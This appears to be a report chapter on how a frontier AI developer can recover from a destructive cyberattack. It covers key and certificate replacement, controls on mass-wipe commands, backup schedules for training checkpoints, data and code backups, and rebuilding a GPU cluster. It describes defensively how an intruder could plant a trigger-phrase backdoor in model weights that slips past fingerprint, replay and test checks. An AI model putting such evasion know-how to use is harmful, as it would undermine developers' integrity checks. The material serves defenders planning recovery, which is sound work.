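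The developer's login system uses a signing key to mark logins as genuine. An intruder with a copy of that key could forge a login for any person or program. The developer also has keys for signing its software, and a thief could use one to pass off altered training code as the company's own. Engineers should replace both kinds of key before they restart any jobs. After replacing a software key, they need to re-sign the versions they trust and make every machine reject signatures made with the old key.

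A Kubernetes cluster also issues certificates, files that let machines and administrators prove who they are. Closing someone's company account does not cancel a certificate they already hold, and Kubernetes has no built-in way to cancel one before it expires. If an intruder has copied long-lived certificates, engineers may have to replace the authority that issued them and then the certificate on every machine. This is often easier while the cluster is already down.

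Frontier developers often rent computing from several cloud providers and use one company login for all of them. If an intruder takes over the identity system, every provider will accept the intruder's logins. Each provider also keeps its own list of outside login systems to trust, and the intruder may have added one, so staff have to inspect these settings at every provider even after cleaning the central directory. They also need an emergency account at each provider that works without the company login. The first provider where they regain control is a natural place for the isolated recovery environment.

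AI agents have their own credentials and may also pick up others, as PocketOS's agent did. Entra's backups now cover agents' accounts, but not a database password that an agent keeps somewhere else. After an attack, the developer should stop all its agents and revoke their access before it rebuilds, because an intruder could be using their tokens, and an agent that keeps retrying an old task could interfere with the repairs. Agents may be very useful in the recovery, for example to compare thousands of settings with an old export. Any agents used this way should get new credentials that expire quickly and don't allow them to delete anything.

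### Controls on mass-wipe commands

Microsoft published advice on securing Intune three days after the Stryker attack, and CISA (2026) endorsed it in an alert on 18 March. Both recommend giving each administrator only the powers the job needs, requiring login methods that a fake website cannot capture, and requiring a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. To limit administrators' powers, Health-ISAC's *Best Practices*, from an information-sharing group for the health sector, recommends removing the power to wipe devices in bulk from everyday roles and limiting each administrator to a defined set of devices.

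Microsoft's *Use Access policies to require Multi Admin Approval* describes how approval works. When an administrator asks to wipe a device and gives a reason, Intune holds the request until a member of the approval group accepts or rejects it from a different account. After an approval, the first administrator still has to confirm the action before Intune carries it out. The rule also applies to requests from programs. Intune does not notify the approvers, so in an emergency somebody has to phone them.

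Neither CISA's alert nor Microsoft's advice recommends limiting the number of wipes. WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, a blog post by a technology reseller, describes such a limit in Omnissa's Workspace ONE, a rival to Intune. If administrators wipe more than a set number of devices within a set time, the software pauses further wipes until somebody unlocks them. At the reported pace of the Stryker attack, about 440 devices a minute, a limit of 100 an hour would have paused the wiping in about 14 seconds, unless the attackers had turned it off first. WWT recommends an immediate alert if anyone turns off the limit.

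Perez considers second-person approval the control that would have directly prevented most mass wipes. It could plausibly stop an intruder who controls one Intune administrator's account, but Stryker's attackers reportedly created a Global Administrator. Microsoft's list of protected changes covers roles and approval rules inside Intune, but does not mention membership of the approval group. An intruder who can add a member to that group may be able to supply the second approval. A company should restrict who can edit the group and set an alert for any change to it.

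None of these controls would have removed the malicious file that investigators later found inside Stryker's network, or stopped the attackers from doing damage with another tool. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* similarly argues that CISA's measures secure administrators' access without fully addressing the wider architecture. In Ukraine, Sandworm spread its deletion tool through Active Directory, where Intune's approval rules do not apply. Those rules would not protect a Linux training cluster either, since an intruder would delete its storage through Kubernetes or a cloud provider's website. A developer needs to require a second person's approval and limit deletions in those systems too.

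The controls can also delay the recovery. If the attack erases the approvers' laptops, nobody can approve anything until they have new ones. The developer may also need to wipe thousands of infected machines itself, and with a limit of 100 an hour, wiping 40,000 laptops would take almost 17 days. Microsoft advises companies to write down an emergency procedure and review every change made under it. The procedure should name the people who can raise the limit, and they will need a clean laptop to do it.

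## Copying model checkpoints so that a training run survives

Once the identity system works again, engineers can log in to storage, but they can resume a training run only if a complete checkpoint survived the attack. Large runs already save checkpoints many times a day because their hardware breaks often, but an intruder with the training job's permissions could destroy most of them. A developer can fix this by storing another copy. A checkpoint is small compared with the training data, and storing one costs far less than repeating a day of training.

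### What a checkpoint contains and how large it is

At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move it. The processors do most of the arithmetic with 2-byte weights, but rounding would erase very small changes, so the optimizer also keeps a 4-byte version of each weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for both versions and the two averages at 14 bytes per parameter, the engineers' term for an individual weight.

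For a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, the sizes are:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for running the model | 2 | 4 TB |
| More precise weights for training | 4 | 8 TB |
| Average of the gradients | 4 | 8 TB |
| Average of the squared gradients | 4 | 8 TB |
| Full training state | 14 | 28 TB |

This is a realistic size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model at Meta with 2 trillion parameters.

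The total depends on the software and the optimizer. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a system that doesn't save the 2-byte weights, because it can recalculate them from the 4-byte ones on loading. Its checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model took up about 2 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, needs only one running average, so the formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) gives a total of 10 bytes per parameter. The full state of the hypothetical model would therefore take up between 20 and 28 TB.

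A developer could save space by copying only the weights, but *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer's values as essential for restarting a run. Engineers could probably still start a new run from the weights alone, as they do when fine-tuning a finished model, but the model's performance might drop at first.

A checkpoint also records the step number, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator and the run's settings. These take up almost no space, but without them the run would repeat some training examples or skip others. Meta's researchers require a run to use each batch of data exactly once, so their software saves the data position at every step.

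After an attack, engineers may have recovered only part of the cluster. Olmo-core's checkpoints don't depend on which processor held which piece of the model, so engineers should be able to load them on a cluster with a different layout. The paper reports no test of this, so a developer that relies on this feature should try it in a drill.

Bandwidth is no obstacle to copying a checkpoint daily. At 100 gigabits per second, the full 28 TB state takes about 37 minutes to copy (224 trillion bits divided by 100 billion bits per second), and the 4 TB of weights alone take just over five. At a tenth of that speed, the full state would take just over six hours. Deciding which accounts may write, read and delete the copies is harder.

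### Saves that protect against hardware faults

Meta's engineers estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job each time would take up to ten of those minutes, leaving only 44 percent of the time for training. The job saves a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If it had to resume from that checkpoint after each failure, it would often fail again before saving the next one.

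Meta therefore divides the job into 10 to 20 groups of GPUs, each holding a complete copy of the model and the optimizer's values. When one group fails, the others keep training, and the failed group later fetches the current state from one of them. According to Salpekar and colleagues, this cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent.

Three other systems published in 2026 also avoid using remote storage for every fault. TierCheck keeps copies in the machine's own memory, a neighbouring machine's memory and remote storage. It saves small, compressed changes at every step and a full checkpoint much less often, and after a failure it loads the nearest surviving copy. Han and colleagues tested it on 16 GPUs with models of up to 40 billion parameters. With 20-billion-parameter models, it recovered in about 9 seconds from a crashed program, 18 seconds from a broken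 machine and 24 to 26 seconds from a power cut to a whole rack. Saving at every step made training 11 to 15 percent slower on the largest models. The compression discards most of each large gradient, so the recovered state is close but not identical to the original.

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) copies the optimizer's values to a neighbouring machine's memory at every step. It doesn't need to copy the weights, because other machines in the job already hold them. When a machine breaks, the system replaces it with a spare and rebuilds the missing state from the neighbours, while the rest of the job waits without shutting down. In tests on 32 to 512 GPUs, recovery took 17 to 30 seconds, compared with about 150 seconds to restart from a checkpoint. Most of that time was spent reconnecting the GPUs to one another. The copying caused no measurable slowdown, even with a 65-billion-parameter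 model.

Besides loading quickly, PHOENIX reduces how much training must be repeated after a failure. In one simulation, the job failed 2,366 steps after its last saved checkpoint. An ordinary restart would have repeated about 82 minutes of training, whereas PHOENIX had to repeat one step at most.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) handles failures that stop the training program but leave the hardware usable. A separate program owns the GPU memory, so the model's state stays there when the training program crashes. A second training program waits on the same machine, ready to take over. Leto also stores extra data in ordinary memory so that it can rebuild small damaged areas of the state. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, it recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, at least 3.6 times faster than the best alternative tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, the job spent over 95 percent of its time on useful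 training, but only if every failure left the hardware usable. If the hardware breaks, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

The three sets of recovery times are hard to compare because the researchers tested different kinds of failure on different hardware. None of the physical tests used a cluster close to frontier size, and PHOENIX's recovery time grew with the number of GPUs. The designs probably still save time at that size, but a planner shouldn't assume recovery in 30 seconds.

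### Why an intruder can destroy all of these copies

All these systems are designed for faults that hit a few machines at a time. Xie and colleagues calculate that, if failures are independent, a machine and the neighbour holding its copy would both fail in the same step in about one in 78,000 runs of 100,000 steps. The calculation is reasonable for broken hardware, but it does not apply to an intruder who can send one command to every machine. Meta's method keeps 10 to 20 complete copies of the model in memory, and restarting every server would erase them all. Defenders could also erase them by accident if, like Maersk, they shut everything down to stop an attack.

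A checkpoint on a training machine's local disk survives a restart, but not malware that wipes the disk. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system that saves its full 923 GB checkpoint to a local disk in about 70 seconds. The researchers accepted that they would lose the checkpoint if they had to replace the machine. That risk is reasonable for a run that its owners can afford to repeat, but too great for a frontier developer's only full checkpoint.

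Checkpoints in remote storage may still be exposed to an intruder, because the training job usually has permission to delete files there as well as write them. Old checkpoints have to be removed because the 2-trillion-parameter model, saving every 33 minutes, would produce about 1.2 petabytes of them a day. In TierCheck, the training job removes them itself. In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, each clean-up brought remote storage back down to 228 GiB, about the size of one full checkpoint. An intruder who stole the job's login could delete that checkpoint too. If the intruder had instead corrupted the model a day earlier, engineers would have no older version to return to.

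Having a separate program with its own login delete old checkpoints would help, since the training job would no longer need permission to delete anything. The storage system would also have to stop the job from overwriting existing files. Storage administrators could still delete everything, so some copies have to be kept where no account on the training cluster can change them.

### A schedule for the copies

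A developer could keep its frequent saves for hardware faults and add a daily copy and a weekly one for attacks. With the figures used so far, the schedule would look like this:

| Copy | How often | Who can destroy it | Most training lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring machine's memory | Every step | Anyone who can restart the machines | Under a minute |
| Remote storage | Every 33 minutes | Storage administrators, and usually the training job | A little over half an hour |
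| Separate write-once store | Daily | No account, for 30 days | About 25 hours |
| Tape in a locked room | Weekly | Someone with access to the room | Almost 8 days |

The backup system should pull the daily copy from the cluster's storage. If the training job pushed the copy instead, it would need a login for the backup store, and an intruder could steal that login. The backup system needs only permission to read the checkpoints. It should run in its own account, with its own administrators, and accept no connections from the cluster.

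The backup system also has to copy a complete checkpoint, which is hard because thousands of processes each write their own piece. Other systems could borrow TierCheck's simple method, in which each process uploads its piece and leaves a marker, and a coordinator publishes a final marker once all the others are there. The backup system should wait for that final marker, then copy every piece along with the matching position in the training data, the settings and the version of the training software. It should copy the files without loading them, because loading a file could run code that an intruder has hidden in it.

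An intruder who controls the cluster could stop producing checkpoints, or produce useless ones, and wait for the good copies to expire. The backup system should raise an alarm if a day passes without a complete checkpoint, or if the checkpoint size suddenly changes. Staff can then extend the locks on the older copies.

Staff can make the weekly tape from the newest daily copy, so the tape drive never has to connect to the cluster. One drive writing 400 megabytes a second would take about 19 hours. Twelve weekly tapes would cover a 60-day intrusion plus two weeks to respond.

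#### What the copies cost

If each of 100,000 GPUs costs $2 an hour, a lost day of training costs $4.8 million. Thirty daily copies of 28 TB each take up 840 TB. Storing them costs $16,800 a month at two cents per gigabyte a month, the price assumed earlier for write-once storage. The money lost in one day would pay for that storage for almost 24 years. At the same price, twelve weekly copies would add under $7,000 a month. The people who run the backup system will probably cost more than the storage.

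At these prices, a frontier developer should copy its checkpoints at least daily. With daily copies, an attack would destroy half a day of training on average, worth $2.4 million. Copying every six hours would reduce the average loss to three hours, saving $1.8 million per attack. The extra copies would cost about $40,000 a year if the developer kept them for only two days, so they would be worth making if the chance of an attack were above roughly 2 percent a year. However, they would help only if the newest copy were clean, so they would be useless if an intruder had been altering the model for weeks.

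During an attack, delaying the cluster's shutdown so that the job can finish one more remote save would give the intruder extra minutes to delete things. Half an hour of training on this cluster is worth about $100,000, which is too little to justify that risk.

### Choosing a copy to restart from

The newest surviving copy preserves the most work, but engineers need to check that nobody has altered it. The quickest check is to compare the files' fingerprints, or hashes, with ones recorded before the attack. Each time the job saves a checkpoint, it sends the fingerprints to a separate service, which adds the date and a digital signature. Anyone can verify the signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The service keeps the key off the cluster so that an intruder there can't alter a checkpoint and sign the new version.

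This check is fast even for a very large model. A hundred programs each reading a gigabyte per second would read 28 TB in under five minutes.

Fingerprints also catch mistakes that other checks miss. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that researchers compared the fingerprints of public checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, a widely studied language model, and found that some files with different labels contained identical weights. The files loaded normally, and their sizes did not reveal the problem. This duplication was accidental, but the same checks would also fail to show engineers that they had restored the wrong checkpoint under the right name.

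#### Repeating a short stretch of training

Engineers can also load a checkpoint, repeat a few training steps with the same data, and compare the result with weights saved at the end of those steps. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to catch scientists who fake a training run. The scientist records fingerprints of the checkpoints on a shared ledger that nobody can change unnoticed. A verifier then repeats randomly chosen stretches of the run.

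If a share s of the stretches is fake and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. With a tenth of the run faked, 20 repeats would catch it about 88 percent of the time. If only one stretch in a thousand were fake, they would catch it 2 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore likely to expose a largely invented run but miss a single change by an intruder. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method only on models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, millions of times smaller than a frontier model.

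In the same experiments, fake runs that replayed genuine statistics looked as normal as honest runs in every statistical test the researchers tried. A training log that shows a smooth record of the model's errors is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is clean.

To make replay possible, the daily copy should include the weights from a second save, perhaps 20 steps after the main one, and a list of the data used in between. That adds 4 TB a day. Repeating 20 steps would take about seven minutes on the full cluster or at least 11 hours on 1,000 GPUs, plus the time to start the job. Engineers could run the replay on 1,000 GPUs while others rebuild the rest of the cluster. A successful replay also shows that the rebuilt software behaves like the old software, which the engineers have to confirm anyway.

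The two results will rarely match exactly. *OVIG* (2026), which describes another replay system, explains that repeats can differ slightly even without tampering, because processors add numbers in different orders. Engineers therefore have to allow a small difference, and an intruder's change could be smaller than that. Meta's engineers use a stricter method to find faulty servers. They switch off the features that make results vary, which slows training, then run the same training several times on single machines and look for any checkpoint that differs. This would be useful for testing rebuilt servers, but much harder to do for a frontier run, because the original run would also have had to use the slower settings.

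#### Comparing test results

Engineers can test the restored model and compare its scores with those recorded for the same checkpoint before the attack. They should keep the old scores outside the cluster, together with some tests that an intruder could not have seen.

Meta's experience suggests that evaluations catch serious damage. They revealed silent corruption caused by faulty hardware, and engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The investigations took from several hours to several days, even though the faults were random and nobody was trying to hide them. An intruder could make a much smaller change that affected the model only when a user typed a particular phrase, and ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it.

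Engineers can sensibly check the fingerprints of every copy first, then test the newest few that pass, and finally replay a stretch of training from the one they want to use.

### Weights altered before signing

A valid signature shows only that a file has not changed since the service signed it. If an intruder changes the weights in memory before the job saves them, the service will sign the altered version, and every later checkpoint will build on it. Replay will not reveal the change either, because it starts from the altered weights and correctly reproduces what followed. Neither check will reveal that an intruder changed the training data if the job then trained on it normally.

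Suppose an intruder gets in on day 0, alters the weights in memory on day 20, alters a saved file on day 40 before the backup system copies it, and wipes the cluster on day 60:

| Copy from | Fingerprint | Replay | Test scores | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day before day 0 | Matches | Matches | Normal | Clean |
| Day 10 | Matches | Matches | Normal | Clean, but hard to prove |
| Day 30 | Matches | Matches | Probably normal | Altered |
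| Day 40 | Does not match | Probably does not match | Perhaps normal | Altered twice |
| Day 59 | Matches | Matches | Probably normal | Altered |

The three checks would reject the day 40 copy and accept the one from day 59, which still contains the change made on day 20.

A record of every training step would make it harder for an intruder to hide a change to the model's weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record, and assumes that the attacker controls the training program and its data, memory and storage. The system takes a fingerprint of the model before and after each step and adds it to a signed chain. Each step must start from the state in which the previous one ended, so an intruder who alters the weights between steps risks breaking the chain. An intruder could instead disguise the change as a training step, and the system would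 catch this only if it happened to choose that step for replay. The practical version also depends on the attacker being unable to copy or imitate a hidden program on the same machine, which is a strong assumption when the intruder has full administrator rights.

Keeping such a detailed record also made training up to 19 percent slower on a 2-billion-parameter model. If the slowdown were the same at frontier scale, a 100-day run would take 19 more days and cost an extra $91 million. Signing the regular checkpoints costs almost nothing, so most developers would probably do that instead and accept the gap.

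A training run that fails every 18 minutes recovers about 80 times a day, and a system like TierCheck may leave the weights slightly different each time. The job should record every recovery in a log stored outside the cluster, so that investigators can tell these differences from an intruder's changes.

If engineers can't rule out an early change, the only copy they can fully trust is one from before the intruder arrived. In the example, going back that far would throw away 60 days of training, worth $288 million. But if good logs showed that the intruder spent the first 55 days on office computers without reaching the cluster, engineers could restart from day 54 and lose six days, or about $29 million.

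## Protecting training data, code and research records

To resume a training run from a clean checkpoint, engineers still need the same training files, in the same order, and the code that reads them. Much of what a developer stores is public web text, which is bulky but fairly easy to replace, unlike the much smaller research records.

### Sorting data by how it could be replaced

| Data | If no copy survives | What to keep |
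|---|---|---|
| Web pages from a public archive | Download the same files again, if the archive still has them | A list of the files and their fingerprints |
| Web pages the developer collected itself | Collect them again, with different results | At least the extracted text |
| Filtered and deduplicated text | Recompute it, if the raw pages and the code survive | The code and settings, plus the finished set for any current run |
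| Synthetic text | Generate it again, with different wording | The text itself |
| Licensed material | Ask the licensor to deliver it again | A copy, with the contracts |
| Human feedback | Pay people to repeat the work | Several copies |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Rebuild them one by one | Code, machine images and scoring programs |
| Usage records | No remedy | A copy, within the limits promised to users |
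| Experiment logs | Rerun the experiments | Several copies |

The main public archive is Common Crawl, a non-profit project that publishes large collections of web pages, known as dumps. The dumps survive if an intruder wipes a developer's storage, but the web pages the developer collected itself have no such outside copy.

Human feedback consists largely of people's judgements about which of two model answers is better. Suppose a developer has 10 million of these comparisons, each of which takes up 10 kilobytes and cost $5 to collect. Replacing them would cost $50 million and probably take months, whereas storing the 100 gigabytes would cost $2 a month at the cloud price used earlier.

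A reinforcement-learning environment gives a model a task, a place to attempt it and a program that scores the result. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models, mentions sandboxes, search engines and simulated users. Environments like these are mostly software, but they may stop working if an outside package or website changes, so developers should store complete machine images as well as the code.

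Usage records are harder to protect because users may have a right to delete them. Write-once storage would keep a deleted conversation until the lock expired. A developer can use a lock shorter than the deletion deadline it has promised, or encrypt each user's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The keys then need protected backups, and the developer must be able to destroy a user's key in those backups as well.

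### How large the stores are

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CypherTurn* (2026) lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) gives 20.7 trillion for its model, and four of the K2-Horizon models share a training set of 22 trillion tokens. The leading American companies mostly keep their figures secret.

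These sets take up little space. K2-Horizon's larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, more than 2 bytes can represent, so a developer might store each token in 4 bytes. GLM-5's whole training set would then take up 114 terabytes, about four times as much as the full training state of the 2-trillion-parameter model in the checkpoint example.

The raw data is far larger. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) puts Common Crawl's raw pages from 2013 to 2024 at roughly 5.9 petabytes and the plain text extracted from them at 751 terabytes. One version of Common Crawl, used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), contains 240 trillion tokens, more than eight times GLM-5's training set.

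Removing data that training doesn't need can save a lot of space. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that converting a 2-terabyte dataset to tokens and dropping unneeded fields reduced it to 25 gigabytes. That dataset held compiled programs that compressed poorly, and ordinary text would shrink much less.

### Restoring ten petabytes

A developer that adds images, video and its own web collection to the public archives could easily hold 10 petabytes of data. Moving it over a connection of 400 gigabits per second would take about 56 hours at full rate.

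Both ends of the connection also have to keep up with its 50 gigabytes a second. Reading tape that fast would take 125 drives at 400 megabytes a second each.

Small files can slow a restore more than the network does, because the storage system has to create an entry for each one. A 10-petabyte dataset of files averaging 2 megabytes contains 5 billion files, and a system that creates 10,000 files a second would need 139 hours to create them all. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by packing small files into 1-gigabyte archives before backing them up. The system would then create only 10 million files, which takes about 17 minutes, though engineers may have to unpack the archives later.

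Engineers also have to check that the data arrived intact. They can calculate each file's checksum as it arrives, which adds little time but misses errors made while writing to disk. Reading everything back catches those errors too, but takes another 56 hours at the same speed.

Other teams will want to use the connection at the same time to copy checkpoints, machine images and software. If the data gets half the capacity, the transfer takes 111 hours. In this example, creating the small files would still take longest, at 139 hours, and reading everything back would bring the total to about eight days.

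The main training run doesn't have to wait that long. Copying GLM-5's 114 terabytes over the full connection would take 38 minutes, so engineers should restore the finished training set before the raw pages.

### Storing recipes in place of outputs

A developer can save space by keeping what it needs to regenerate a dataset instead of the dataset itself. It needs the code, the exact version of every software library, the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine random choices such as shuffling), and a list of source files with their fingerprints. *K2-Horizon* released 21.6 terabytes of training data, but for the later training stages it released programs that can regenerate the data instead.

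Rule-based filtering is a good candidate for a recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes filtering 104 Common Crawl dumps with simple rules, which removed 76 percent of the pool, and then discarding text that wasn't in English. This took 1,030 hours of server time and cost about $11,300. If roughly a fifth of the 751 terabytes of extracted text survived such filtering, storing the result would cost about $3,200 a month, which would exceed the cost of filtering again after four months.

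Recomputing is still slower than restoring. A hundred rented servers would need about ten hours to repeat the Olmo filtering, while restoring the output over the full connection could take less than an hour. The servers would also need the raw text first, which might also have to be restored.

More elaborate processing takes longer. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, about an older Arabic language model, reports that deduplicating and filtering 21 dumps and some curated data took 381 hours on 768 processor cores. At that rate, 104 dumps would take 79 days. A frontier developer would use many more cores but would have to find them while recovering from an attack.

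Recipes can also fail to reproduce the original data. Olmo's rules give the same result whatever order the pages are read in, but deduplication may not, because which near-identical page the program keeps can depend on which it reads first. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes training two language models to judge the quality of web pages, so anyone repeating that work would need the weights of both.

Synthetic text is worth storing in full because it is expensive to regenerate. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it. Assuming one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second, repeating this would take 556,000 GPU-hours, or 56 hours on 10,000 GPUs, and cost $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The text would occupy 40 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, cost $800 a month to store and take 13 minutes to restore. A regenerated version would also have different wording, unless the developer had kept the generating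 model and could reproduce its random choices exactly.

Most developers should probably store recipes for everything, and outputs for anything that takes a lot of compute to reproduce. They should also store the exact tokenised set for the current run, even if it was quick to make, because the position recorded in the checkpoint would be wrong if the set changed slightly.

If a developer loses both the recipe for its training data and the resulting dataset, it could start from a public dataset. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes FineWeb, a cleaned web collection of more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and the open software behind it. This would be enough to start training a model, but a frontier developer has presumably worked hard to make its own data better than FineWeb.

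### South Korea's G-Drive

South Korea's government lost about 858 terabytes of officials' files in a fire at a state data centre in Daejeon because it had never backed them up. The fire started on 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery ignited while workers were moving batteries. The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) ("Directions for AI government infrastructure governance and innovation"), an official review, reports that the fire burned out one server room and stopped all 709 government systems at the centre.

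The burnt room held G-Drive, an internal file store with 125,000 users. According to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, an interior ministry official called it "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and confirmed that it had no backup. Tom's Hardware quoted an unnamed source who said G-Drive was too large to back up.

The store's size was a poor reason not to back it up. It held less than 7 gigabytes per user, and a copy would have fit on 48 tapes of 18 terabytes each. Cloud storage at two cents per gigabyte would have cost about $17,000 a month. The government may have had good reasons to keep its files out of a commercial cloud, but those reasons wouldn't rule out storing tapes in a guarded building.

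Final reports probably survived, because officials also filed them in a separate document system. Drafts and working notes were not protected this way, and one ministry had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive. Asia Business Daily's *Public Officials Share 'G Drive Recovery' Manual* reported that officials circulated instructions for recovering their work from hidden files. An AI developer that backed up only finished results would lose its researchers' notes in the same way.

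The other systems lost little data, but full recovery took 95 days. In Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*, the data centre's director said that, apart from G-Drive, the only substantial loss was data from the day of the fire. A data-centre official told the committee that restoring backups by hand and buying new equipment had taken a long time. The government's list of affected systems was also incomplete at first, with 647 systems a week after the fire and 709 later.

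The committee has proposed targets for rebuilding important systems that range from under an hour to five days. It still recommends remote backups for the least important systems, such as websites and messaging. Under that recommendation, even a low-ranked store like G-Drive would have had a second copy.

### Kyoto University's supercomputer

Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that the university's backup program deleted about 77 terabytes, in some 34 million files, between 14 and 16 December 2021. The files belonged to 14 research groups, and nobody had updated any of them since 3 December, so finished work was at greater risk than work in progress.

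The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), took full responsibility. In an apology quoted by The Stack, HPE said the backup script included a command to delete old log files. Its staff replaced the script while the previous version was still running. The computer loaded the new version partway through, with some of its variables undefined, so the command deleted researchers' files instead of logs.

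Ten of the groups could restore their files from backups, but four could not. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 28 terabytes had no backup, including about 8 terabytes of research data that were permanently lost. The remaining 20 terabytes may have been temporary files or results that researchers could recompute.

Even the groups with backups could have lost their data. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* explains that the backup was a periodically synchronised copy, and each synchronisation immediately removed anything missing from the original. A synchronisation after the faulty command could have deleted the good copies too. The university now keeps deleted files for about a week. It suspended backups until 31 January while it fixed the problem, so new work was not backed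 up for more than six weeks.

A backup program that could only read the originals would have prevented the Kyoto loss. Size alone doesn't explain the loss, since the system did back up many large files. Kyoto also advised users to copy important files elsewhere, but many people ignore such advice. After Ukrainian drone strikes destroyed nearly 3 percent of the data at Yandex, the Russian internet company, its cloud business blamed customers for not making backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*, it now applies backup rules by default. This seems a better policy than relying on advice.

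### Source code and the systems around it

Source code is easier to recover because engineers keep copies on their laptops. Most software teams track changes with Git, and an ordinary Git copy, or clone, includes the project's whole history up to the engineer's last update. If the central server is lost, staff can collect clones from several laptops and use the newest. Git also calculates a fingerprint for each version from its contents and history, so two clones with the same latest fingerprint almost certainly match.

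A developer shouldn't rely only on the copies of code on engineers' laptops. An attack like the one on Stryker would erase the laptops too, and few engineers will have copies of old or obscure projects. K2-Horizon's code is spread over 17 repositories (separately stored projects), and a large company may have thousands. Some laptops will also be infected, so engineers should copy only the code from them and inspect it in the isolated recovery environment.

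Clones of a code repository leave out much of what engineers need to turn the code into running software. The build system, which does this automatically, has its own settings and passwords, often on one server. Large files may be in separate storage. Discussions of proposed changes and records of who approved them usually exist only on the code-hosting service. Investigators will want the approval records after an attack, because unreviewed changes are an obvious place to look for tampering.

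The developer should therefore export all of this every night to write-once storage, along with copies of the outside software packages it uses. If everything except the large files comes to a terabyte, each full copy costs $20 a month. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists version control and secure storage of data and logs as necessary from design to operation. But a developer could do both on one server, so it also needs the separate copies.

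Engineers can test the export by building the training software on a clean machine with no connection to the company's network. If the build fails because a package or setting is missing, they can add it to the export.

### Records of what failed

Experiment logs show what researchers tried and what happened. Failures are particularly easy to lose because finished code and weights contain little trace of them. The Olmo researchers tested a published set of filtering rules and found that only two improved their data. The K2 Team found that its usual reinforcement learning for mathematics reduced the variety of its smallest model's answers, so it alternated mathematics with coding. Without these records, a new team might easily repeat both mistakes.

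Repeating lost experiments takes up a larger share of researchers' time than of the computing budget. Suppose a developer loses the records of 2,000 failed experiments, each of which used 500 GPU-hours and three days of a researcher's time. Running them all again would cost $2 million in computing, and 10,000 GPUs could finish in about four days, but the work would take 100 researchers 60 working days, or twelve weeks. In practice, researchers would remember some results and skip experiments that no longer mattered, so the real loss would be smaller.

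Developers often keep these records on several outside services. The K2 Team, for example, keeps its models on Hugging Face, its training logs on Weights & Biases and its code on GitHub. Other people may have copies because its work is public, but a private developer can't rely on that.

A developer should export its logs, notebooks and internal discussions at least weekly to an account that does not use the company login. The exports should be in plain text or simple tables, so that the developer can still read them if it loses access to the original service.

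## Bringing a wiped GPU cluster back into service

A developer that has a clean checkpoint, the data and the code still needs a working cluster. Suppose an intruder has wiped a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each, without damaging the hardware. Engineers isolate the network that controls the servers, make sure the firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs each device) is safe, and reinstall the servers. They then restore the switches and storage, restart the scheduler, test the hardware and restart the training job, first on a small part of the cluster and then on all of it.

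### Why servers can be quicker to reinstall than laptops

Maersk's staff had to bring USB sticks to tens of thousands of PCs in offices around the world. A cluster's servers, by contrast, are nearly identical and housed in a few buildings. Staff can control them remotely even when their disks are empty, because each has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can switch the server on and make it load an operating system over the network.

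*From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026) describes how the GPU cloud company Crusoe installs software on its servers. Each server loads a temporary operating system into memory, which lets Crusoe's software update the firmware, erase the disks and install the permanent system. This takes about 78 minutes if all the firmware needs updating, and under 20 if none does. Each server goes through the process independently, so a large batch takes little longer than a single server. In a recent deployment, installation succeeded on the first pass for 730 of 741 servers, and the other 11 had hardware faults.

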